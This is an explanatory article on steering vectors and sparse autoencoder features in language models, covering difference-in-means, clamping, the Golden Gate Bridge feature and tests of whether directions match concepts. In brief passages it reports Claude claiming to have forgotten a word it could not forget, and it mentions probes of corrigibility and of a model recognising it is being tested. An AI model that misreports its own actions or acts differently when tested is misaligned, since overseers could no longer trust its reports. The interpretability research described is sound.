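# Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features as matches for human concepts

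## Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features explained

Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features are two kinds of direction in the internal activity of a language model. Researchers use both to detect a concept in a text, such as an apology or a famous bridge, and to push the model's writing towards or away from that concept. They build a steering vector for a concept chosen in advance, usually by comparing texts that contain the concept with texts that do not. Training a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled text produces thousands or millions of features at once, which are named afterwards. Both methods belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained networks, and rest on the assumption that a concept people can name corresponds to a direction in the model.

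### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A sampling step picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that perform the same kind of calculation with different learned weights. Each token has a list of numbers at every layer, typically several thousand long, called its activation.

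Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, rather than overwriting that activation. The running total passed from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it. This additive design makes steering easy, because if a researcher adds a vector to the total at a middle layer, every later layer computes with the changed sum.

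A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that settle its meaning come later. Researchers who want the activation for a whole text therefore have to choose which tokens to use. Some use only the last token, and others use all of them and then average the scores or keep the highest.

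### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. An activation would then be a weighted sum of directions, such as one for apology and one for past tense. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

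A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a few thousand directions are far fewer than the concepts that appear in ordinary writing. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using directions that are almost at right angles. High-dimensional spaces hold a great many of these. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Superposition also relies on most concepts being absent from most texts, since small overlaps do little harm when few directions are active at once.

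In two dimensions the overlap is large enough to see. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B the direction (0.6, 0.8). A token that carries B at strength 5 and no A has the activation (3, 4). Its dot product with A's direction is 3, which falsely indicates that A is present. The vector (1, −0.75) is a better detector for A because its dot product with (3, 4) is 0, and it still gives 1 for every unit of A. So when directions overlap, the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that carries it.

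Neither hypothesis is established. Toy networks do exhibit superposition, but Templeton and colleagues call the theory "pragmatically useful" and add that it "still isn't that tested". They also find it quite plausible that some features spread over surfaces of several dimensions. A single direction would capture only part of such a feature.

### Difference in means

The simplest steering vector is the difference in means, or DiffMean. It takes two sets of activations, H⁺ from texts with the concept and H⁻ from texts without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

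v = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detection and steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed this from 144 examples per concept, then rescaled v to length 1. Half the examples were responses that another language model wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses to unrelated instructions.

Here is the calculation on six invented texts, three with an apology and three without. To keep the example small, each text has one activation made up of two numbers.

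| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Apology 1 | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Apology 2 | (6, 1) | 5.4 |
| Apology 3 | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
| No apology 1 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| No apology 2 | (2, −2) | 0.4 |
| No apology 3 | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

The apologies average (5, 2) and the other texts (1, −1), so the difference is v = (4, 3). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector w = (0.8, 0.6). The score in the last column is the dot product of each activation with w. For the first apology, that is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0. Any cut-off between 0.6 and 5.0 separates the two groups, so w detects apologies perfectly on these texts.

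The direction may detect apologies or something that goes with them, because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. If the first number tracked regret and the second tracked only the word "sorry", the word would still contribute to the direction.

One precaution is to make the two sets as alike as possible. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), by Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, applies a paired version of the method to 340 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Each question occurs twice, once with the answer "(A)" appended and once with "(B)". One answer expresses the behaviour and the other does not, and the letter that expresses it varies at random. Mayne and colleagues took the activation at the answer letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged the 340 differences.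 This is still a difference in means, but the question's topic cancels out because both halves of each pair share it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, shallow network that engineers train on the activations of a language model, while the language model itself stays as it is. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

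f = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. The function s sets low entries to zero. Its simplest form, ReLU, zeroes negative entries, and a variant called JumpReLU zeroes entries below a learned threshold. Each entry fᵢ of f is the value of one SAE feature on the token. The matching column of W_dec, written dᵢ, is that feature's direction. Apart from the offset, the rebuilt activation is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

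Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The penalty grows with the values in f, so rebuilding an activation from a few features is penalised less than rebuilding it from many. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. Templeton and colleagues used the sum of all fᵢ, each multiplied by the length of dᵢ. Without that length, training could halve the penalty without using fewer features, by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave x̂ unchanged. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models that much later work relies on, were trained with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in f instead.

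The loss has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that if activations are sums of a few concept directions, the best way to rebuild them from a few entries is to find those directions. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a proxy for the interpretability they want, and that they do not know how best to trade accuracy against sparsity.

They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most features in the smallest SAE did not closely match any single neuron, since for 82% of them no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation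 above 0.3 with the feature.

Each feature thus has two vectors, an encoder row for detection and a decoder direction for steering, and Wu and colleagues used them this way. Jørgensen and Hansen do not expect encoder weights to represent a concept cleanly, because a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal it detects. For example, the second number in the vector (1, −0.75) above is there only to cancel concept B. DiffMean uses one vector for both detection and steering.

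### Adding and clamping

The first way to steer is to add a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw

The number α is the steering strength. In the apology example, a new token with the activation (2, 1) scores 2.2. Adding 3w gives (4.4, 2.8), which scores 5.2, the average of the three apologies. Every token moves the same distance, whether or not it already expressed an apology, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction.

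The second way, clamping, needs an SAE. Templeton and colleagues run the activation x through the SAE and record the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild. They then set one feature to a fixed value, decode the altered list of feature values, and add e back so that this part is not lost. They do this at every token position, and the later layers continue from the result.

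Suppose an SAE has no decoder offset and three features with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Suppose also that the encoder returns 2, 1.5 and 0 for the activation (2, 3). The rebuilt activation is (1.6, 2.7), so the error is (0.4, 0.3). Clamping the first feature to 7 changes the decoder's output to (5.6, 5.7), and adding the error back gives a new activation of (6, 6).

The same answer comes from adding 5 × (0.8, 0.6) to the original activation, and 5 is the distance from the old value of 2 to the new value of 7. This is no accident. The decoder is linear, so everything except the clamped feature cancels, which leaves

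x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

where α is now the value to which the feature is clamped. Clamping with the error kept is therefore a form of adding in which the size of the push varies from token to token. A token where the feature is silent gets the full push, and one where it already stands at α gets none.

Some papers steer with SAEs differently. Wu and colleagues added the decoder direction, as they did for DiffMean. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) raises the feature's value by a multiple of the highest value that any feature has on the prompt, and passes on the decoder's output without the error. In the small example, leaving out the error would give (5.6, 5.7) instead of (6, 6). In a real model, leaving it out can remove a considerable part of the original activation, so the text may change because of that loss as well as because the feature is stronger.

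With either method, the steering strength has to be chosen carefully. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training texts, and mostly tried multiples between −10 and 10. At around 100 times that highest value, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token endlessly. Interesting effects usually required values outside the range seen in training. The researchers suspect this is because they change one feature alone, whereas several related features would rise together on ordinary text. If so, successful steering puts the model in a state that ordinary text would rarely produce, and its behaviour there is indirect evidence about the feature's normal role.

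### Opposite starting points

Researchers compute a steering vector for a concept they have already chosen, whereas with an SAE they first learn a set of directions and then work out which concepts those directions match. Subtracting the mean activations of two sets of texts gives a vector even if the model does not represent the chosen concept. An SAE's directions do come from regularities in the model's activations, but there may be no direction for a given concept, and the label that people or language models attach to a feature is a guess from examples.

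Templeton and colleagues give two reasons to start from directions. An SAE needs to be trained only once to yield millions of features, and one or two well-chosen prompts are then often enough to find a relevant one. It can also reveal features that nobody would have thought to look for. In one test, they told Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude claimed to have done so. A feature that responds to internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Someone building steering vectors would have had to think of "internal conflict" first. In favor of starting from concepts, Wu and colleagues note that a supervised collection can take in a new concept at any time without retraining, and DiffMean outperformed SAE features on their benchmark.

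Mayne and colleagues found that running a steering vector through an SAE does not reveal the concepts the vector contains. When they ran their corrigibility vector through a Gemma Scope SAE, the strongest feature had a value of 95.04. A vector of zeros produced the same top feature, with a value of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same for both. A steering vector is much smaller in magnitude than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's offsets largely determine the output. Scaling the vector up does not help, because the subtraction that produces it removes a component common to all activations, and the encoder's offsets exist in part to balance that component.

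A second obstacle is that the encoder cannot return negative values. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour, so a faithful breakdown of the steering vector would need negative amounts of those features. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two texts of each pair first and then subtracting, but they left this for later work.

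### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Steering a network by vector arithmetic predates today's chatbots. Templeton and colleagues trace it to work on generative networks such as GANs, known mainly for producing images. Researchers later applied the idea to language models, building vectors for behaviours such as truthfulness, flattery of the user and refusal. Because these vectors were supervised and their targets were picked in advance, researchers learned little from them about which concepts a model had formed on its own. In 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team reported SAE features that people could readily understand, but in a model with a single layer. Eight months later, the team reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which became famous.

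The Golden Gate Bridge feature belongs to the SAE with 34 million features. Essentially all the texts that activate it most strongly refer to the bridge; at lower values it also responds to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages other than English, and in every one they showed, this feature had a higher average value than any other feature. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

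Anthropic then put a model online for 24 hours with the feature turned up. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says the team had found "millions of concepts" inside the model, including the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The developer Simon Willison, in his own *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), called it "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was Golden Gate. For many people this was the first direct experience of steering, and Anthropic described the feature to them as a concept.

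The research paper claims less than the announcement. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade roughly a thousand texts on which the feature fired, and the texts on which it fired strongly fitted the label very well. This tests whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. They found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. The feature's response to pictures and other languages is evidence against the idea that it detects just one English phrase. But a landmark with a single fixed name is about the easiest concept to test, because texts about the bridge nearly always name it. The word "sorry" is a less reliable sign of an apology, since people can apologise without it and also use it when they aren't apologising.

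## What a direction must do to match a concept

A researcher who calls a direction "apology" is making a claim about all texts, with or without an apology in them. Nobody can check them all, so the choice of which texts to test matters a good deal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text. It must not respond to text without reasoning just because the text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also stay stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and tone but keeps the logic.

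These criteria also apply to other concepts, but they only cover what a direction responds to. Researchers also use directions to steer models, and people decide what counts as an apology, because "apology" is a human category. Adding a test for steering and a test for agreement with people's judgement makes five tests. For each test, the last column of the table gives an invented direction that fails it but could pass the other four.

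| Test | What the direction must do | A supposed apology direction that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Respond to the concept in every setting | Responds to apologies in business letters but not between friends |
| Cue | Stay quiet on surface cues without the concept | Responds to every apology, and also to "a sorry state" |
| Paraphrase | Respond equally when the wording changes and the meaning does not | Responds to apologies only if they contain "sorry" |
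| Steering | Bring in the concept and leave other content alone | Detects apologies well, but adding it also changes the topic |
| Boundary | Separate the concept from its neighbours where people do | Responds to any admission of blame, including "I broke it and I'd do it again" |

The tests can give different results only if each has its own texts. In an ordinary collection, nearly every apology contains "sorry", so the direction that depends on that word would pass the response test there. The cue test needs hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but do not contain it. The boundary test needs texts that express closely related concepts without the usual cue words.

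### Apology and the word "sorry"

Suppose a researcher has two candidate features for apology and measures their mean activations on four kinds of text. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology with "sorry" | I'm sorry I broke your cup. | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Apology without "sorry" | I broke your cup. Please forgive me. | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| "Sorry" without apology | The garden was in a sorry state. | 7.6 | 0.9 |
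| Neither | The garden was full of weeds. | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A quick search for an apology feature would compare ordinary apologies with ordinary texts that aren't apologies, which are roughly the top and bottom rows. These rows differ by 7.8 for A and 5.7 for B, so both look like apology features, and A looks like the better one.

The full table allows two fairer comparisons. The concept effect is the mean of the two apology rows minus the mean of the other two, so that "sorry" is equally common on both sides:

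A: (8.0 + 0.4)/2 − (7.6 + 0.2)/2 = 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3

B: (6.0 + 5.4)/2 − (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 5.7 − 0.6 = 5.1

The wording effect is the mean of the two rows with "sorry" minus the mean of the two without it:

A: (8.0 + 7.6)/2 − (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 7.8 − 0.3 = 7.5

B: (6.0 + 0.9)/2 − (5.4 + 0.3)/2 = 3.45 − 2.85 = 0.6

So A detects the word and B mostly detects the apology. For each feature, the two effects add up to the difference in the quick search (0.3 + 7.5 = 7.8 for A and 5.1 + 0.6 = 5.7 for B), as they would for any four numbers. The quick search therefore measures concept and wording together, and collecting more texts of the same two kinds won't separate them.

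Features that respond to different things can still have the same two effects. A feature with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 responds only to apologies that contain "sorry". One with the values 8, 8, 8 and 0 responds to an apology, the word "sorry", or both. Both features have a concept effect of 4 and a wording effect of 4, but the first fails the paraphrase test and the second fails the cue test. It is therefore safer to look at all four cells than at the two effects alone.

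Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a larger design of this kind to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual method takes the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and tested all 36 pairings with identical task text. Two directions from the same pair had a cosine of 0.9995 when computed on separate halves of the tasks, but directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. The direction depended heavily on the prompts' wording, and more tasks would have made the estimate more precise without reducing that dependence. Noël presents this as a flaw in the method and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

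### Cues that nobody thought of

Crossing the concept with a cue works only for cues that the researcher has thought of. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case where researchers studying truth missed negation. They had trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". After Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

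Adding negations to a test set is easy, but separating truth from wide acceptance is harder. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a usable test set has to consist of settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and widely accepted by scientists. A direction that represents wide acceptance rather than truth would pass on all of them. It would also pass the paraphrase test, because rewording a statement does not make it less accepted. Separating truth from acceptance would take true statements that few people accept, and it is hard to know what a model should have learned about those.

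They also require that a representation of truth work the same way across subjects, whether the statements are about cities or numbers. This is a demanding form of the response test, and it gives some protection against unknown cues, since a cue that accompanies truth in one subject may not do so in another.

### Steering without side effects

A direction can detect a concept perfectly and still steer badly. In the earlier example of two overlapping concepts, the best detector for A was the vector (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to an activation adds 1.56 units of A and removes 0.94 units of B. Subtracting B keeps the detector from responding to B, but it is an unwanted side effect when the vector is used to steer toward A.

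Something similar happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models. Each had the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

rescaled to length 1. Here v is the difference in means, Σ records how activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the difference in means, while a smaller one corrects more strongly for the variation. They compared steering effects at the same side effect, which they measured as the change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. For both concepts in all three models, the best detector was not the best steering direction, and steering worked best closer to the difference in means. They note that equal side effects on neutral sentences may not mean equal disruption elsewhere.

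Steering can also fail on a concept that the model represents. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, so steering has no effect. A failed steering test is therefore evidence that the direction doesn't control the model's output, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

A successful steering result also needs checking, because the steered text may contain only a cue for the concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a logic task in which the models' successes on contradictions nearly always carried the label "contradiction", while their failures carried the label "entailment". A vector built from those successes and failures will largely contrast the two labels, and may just override the answer. One check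 is to build a vector while A stands for "bad", B for "ok" and C for "good", then reassign the letters without changing the vector. When *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) did this on one dataset, the average effect across four models followed the meanings rather than the letters under all five reassignments, although only two models showed this under one of them.

Consistency is a weaker check. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) steers answers to various instructions, has a language model name the most prominent concept that steering adds to each answer, and treats the vector as purer the more similar those concepts are. A vector that always added the word "sorry" would score very well on this measure.

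### Detecting, causing and meaning

Claims that a direction "is" a concept often conflate detecting the concept, causing it, and meaning it. A direction detects a concept if its scores separate texts with the concept from texts without it. It causes the concept if moving activations along it makes the concept appear in the output. It means the concept only if the model itself uses it as a sign of the concept, so that a wrong value leads the model to treat a text as something it is not.

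Detection is the easiest of these to achieve. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites the philosophers' example that smoke carries information about fire. Feature A similarly carries information about apologies in ordinary text, because the word and the act tend to occur together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may not use information that a researcher can read from its activations.

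Steering with a direction can make a concept appear in the output, but this does not show that the direction represents the concept either. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait", which is common when models reason at length. Strengthening it makes the model write "wait" more often, and more reflective text may follow because the model already tends to continue that way after the word. Similarly, strengthening feature A could make a model write "sorry" and then apologise, so a direction that represents only a word could pass a careless steering test.

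Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Saying that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb explains the error only if something inside the model can misrepresent parts of speech. To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes removing it from the activations and leaving the rest unchanged. This is better evidence of use than steering, which adds something the model may not have computed itself.

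Suppose that feature B activates at 6.0 on the sarcastic remark "Well, sorry for existing". If the model replies as though to a sincere apology, and lowering B corrects the reply, then B misrepresented the text. If the model responds to the sarcasm anyway, then B was only a poor detector here and the model relied on something else.

Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. According to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a state with real meaning must be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to mark the error, and a model that predicts the next token well does not seem to have made an error. Harding judges error relative to a task instead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. This disagreement matters little for matching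 directions to concepts. Whoever is right, the five tests can show that a direction detects and causes a concept as people understand it, and showing that the model uses the direction also requires a removal experiment.

### Concepts that are partly wording

The cue and paraphrase tests assume that a concept is separate from its wording, which is false for legal style. Words like "hereinafter" are part of what makes a text sound legal, and a plain-English paraphrase with the same meaning is no longer in legal style. A direction for legal style should have little or no activation on that paraphrase, but its activation should stay about the same when the subject changes from a lease to a will and the style remains. So the researcher has to decide what the rewriting must preserve, and that depends on the concept.

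Politeness depends partly on wording. "Would you mind closing the window?" is polite without "please", and "Will you please shut up" is rude with it, but adding "please" usually makes a request somewhat more polite. Requiring a politeness direction to ignore wording would therefore be a mistake. It would be better to compare the direction with people's ratings of the same four kinds of text. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can also be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed.

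People's ratings will not give a concept one exact boundary. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants labeling concepts consistently mentioned relations to tracks, except for irrelevant concepts, but differed widely in whether they mentioned actions. A direction need not match people's judgments more closely than those judgments match one another.

### Categories without a word

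A model may also sort texts in a way that people have no word for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many directions labelled "correct" or "safe" reflect this kind of sorting. For each question, they add up the probabilities of all the continuations that lead to the same answer and call the total the answer's mass. Models usually give correct answers more mass than wrong ones, so a direction for mass looks like a direction for correctness.

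To separate correctness from probability mass, researchers trained probes to prefer correct answers on questions where the model gave more mass to the wrong answer. On new questions, these probes did worse than a simple baseline based on the answers' average log-probability, while probes trained on questions where the correct answer had more mass did better. Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by mass still beat the baseline at picking correct answers on two datasets. Steering followed the same pattern. In one model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer already had more mass, even if it was wrong.

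"Mass" has no everyday equivalent, but one sentence was enough to explain it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, and in practice identify it by a description in ordinary language. By that definition, mass may well count as a concept, and the only thing wrong with the direction is its label. They also note that researchers may find a concept familiar once they see it, even if they could not have named it in advance.

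A category that nobody can describe briefly is harder to deal with. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that something in a model might play the role of a belief even though we could never interpret it. They would not count it as a belief representation, because it would be of no use to us. By the same reasoning, a direction that fails under every label people try does not match a human concept, but the model may still use it. Harding's removal test could be adapted to check this, since researchers don't need a name for a direction to remove it and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

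## Building a steering vector and checking what it captured

To build a steering vector, a researcher chooses contrasting texts, a layer, the tokens to read, a way of calculating the vector and a steering strength. Each choice can introduce something other than the concept, and the vector may still steer well.

### Choosing the texts

You can make a steering vector from a single pair of texts. In 2023, Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the result to shift the sentiment of the model's writing, as Braun (2025) describes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. But the two words differ in more than sentiment. People write "love song" and "hate crime", so the vector might push towards music as well as warmth, and we can't tell from one pair whether it does.

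Soon afterwards, Panickssery and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which computes a paired difference in means from hundreds of pairs. Mayne and colleagues used this method for corrigibility. One of Braun's pairs is built on the question of whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. If the quick reward were always option B, the vector would contain the letter B as well as the preference, no matter how many pairs were used.

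For most of the 36 behaviours that Braun studied, the vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500. As in Noël's experiment, this stability only shows that there are enough examples.

Shared wording can also make vectors for different concepts similar. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to produce steering vectors from written instructions. In a version that also receives the prompt to be steered, vectors for different concepts resembled one another, which the researchers attribute to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance was much weaker in a version that received only the instruction.

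*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) directly tests whether steering vectors encode the format of the prompts used to build them. For each concept, the researchers build one vector from open questions in English, one from open questions in French and one from multiple-choice questions, using 50 prompts for each. They then test all three on the same task, where the prompt contains three examples of the concept, two examples of English–French translation and a query. The vector should steer the model back to the concept. If the vectors don't encode format, all three should raise the probability of the expected answer by about the same amount.

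### Choosing the tokens and the layer

An activation helps the model predict the next token, so a steering vector partly reflects where in the text the researcher read the activations. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Some prompts ended with the answer letter filled in, and others stopped before it and relied on instructions or examples to bring out the behaviour. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun suggests that the low values arise because choosing an answer letter takes different computations from writing the bracket that follows it.

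Researchers often choose a layer by trying them all and keeping the one where steering works best, as Xu (2026) did for 14 models in *From Geometry to Behavior*. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers a shortcut by scoring how well a concept is aligned with the model's output at each layer. The score's rank correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across families of concepts. But these experiments measure the steering effect as the rise in probability of one chosen token. For one family, the score recommended layer 24 of a 26-layer model, where little computation remains before the output. Choosing a layer by its effect on a single token therefore favours vectors that act on words.

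### Calculating the vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an alternative to the difference in means. This method takes the difference within each pair, then uses principal component analysis to find the axis along which the differences vary most. The method can go wrong even when the texts are well balanced. Suppose the first number of an activation tracks the preference for a quick reward and the second tracks the answer letter. The quick reward is option A in half of the pairs and option B in the rest.

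| Pair | Letter for the quick reward | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 4) |
| 2 | B | (1, −4) |
| 3 | A | (1, 4) |
| 4 | B | (1, −4) |

The mean is (1, 0), so the letter has cancelled out. The first principal component is (0, 1), which represents only the letter, because only the letter varies. Alternating the letters removes the letter's effect from a difference in means, but here it makes the letter the first principal component.

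The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the steering vector. If a letter or phrase separates the two sets of texts better than the concept does, the probe will rely on it. Good separation on the training texts is weak evidence that the probe found the concept. Braun trained probes on 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction nearly always separates them, however one labels them. Braun's probes separated the two sets with little overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer.

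Researchers can also train a vector on the model's output, without contrasting texts. They start with random numbers and adjust them until adding the vector makes the model write the target text. Braun reports that Subramani and colleagues used this method in 2022 to make GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. The method doesn't ensure that the vector represents a concept, because researchers adjust the numbers only to make the target words more likely.

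*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares trained steering vectors with plain differences in activations. In one task, a model has to learn that a code name such as "abcdef" stands for a function such as dividing by four. The plain vector is the average activation over many uses of the function's real name, minus the activation on the code name. It steered well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained from different random starting points also had low cosine similarity with one another, so different directions can work for the same task.

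### Setting the strength

Values of the steering strength α can be compared across papers only if the vectors have similar lengths, and some researchers rescale their vectors to length 1 while others do not. The best value also depends on the model. Xu tried five strengths from 0.5 to 2.0 with an unscaled vector. Google's Gemma 2 models did best at 1.0 and got worse from 1.5 upward, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at 2.0.

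Researchers usually keep the steering strength with the highest score. If the model can get that score just by producing a certain word or answer label, they may choose the strength at which that word or label dominates the output.

### An answer override that looked like a repair

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) describes a steering vector that apparently captured an answer label instead of the intended concept. In the task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered "entailment" to nearly everything. In one set of 16,384 items, it got 99.7% of the entailments right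 and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

The researchers built a vector from the model's successes and failures at layer 13 of 16. In their most detailed description, they averaged the activations over 100 contradictions that the model got right with the help of examples, then subtracted the average over 100 that it got wrong. All 200 items are contradictions, so the two groups have the same logical relation. But the successes end with the word "contradiction" and the failures with "entailment", so whether the model succeeded is almost the same fact as which label it gave. This is the label-outcome confound. Elsewhere the paper describes the successes as nearly all entailments, which would produce a different vector, so it is uncertain exactly how the vector was built.

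When Yuan and Vlachos steered only on contradictions, accuracy on them rose to 100% in all four models they tried. The entailment answers stayed the same only because they hadn't applied steering to those examples.

Their test for such cases, Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps:

1. Find kinds of problem in the same domain, with the same answer labels, on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
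2. Steer on every one of those problems.
3. Measure accuracy again and count the errors that carry the label the vector was meant to bring about.
4. If accuracy stays at or above 95%, treat the vector as a repair. If it falls and most errors carry that label, treat the vector as an override.

The reasoning is that a model that has learned to recognise contradictions should not start finding them in valid entailments. Unrelated problems, such as trivia questions, would not reveal this fault because "contradiction" is not a possible answer to them. The results for Llama were as follows.

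| Vector | Problems in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 500 entailments | 99.6% | 40.4% |
| First principal component | Entailments | 99.6% | 44.2% |
| Late-layer vector from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences | MNLI problems the model could already solve | At least 95% | 35.4% |

Steering with the difference in means raised the number of wrong "contradiction" answers from 2 to 298. The principal component did almost as badly, so changing the calculation did not remove the confound in the examples.

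Several other results suggest that the vector captured the answer label. Steering only at the final answer token got every contradiction right, while steering only during the reasoning before it got none right. A vector built after shuffling which examples counted as successes also scored perfectly on contradictions, so the score did not depend on correct information about success. Adding a constant to the label's output score, without changing any activations, gave the same accuracies as the vector on three other reasoning tests. On one of these, about the positions of blocks, Llama went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", and its accuracy fell from 71% to 29%. The researchers had tuned the constant to match the vector's effect, which makes the agreement less surprising, but it still shows that a constant is enough to explain these results.

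In a DeepSeek model, the vector mainly changed the format of the answers. Accuracy on two of the same tests rose from 0% to 100%, largely because the unsteered model had not answered in the required format.

The evidence for an override is strong at the steering strength used in the test, 1.5, but conflicting at lower strengths. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without ruining it on entailments. Yet their table, which does not restrict steering to contradictions, shows 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5. Their appendix suggests that the perfect scores may cover only contradictions.

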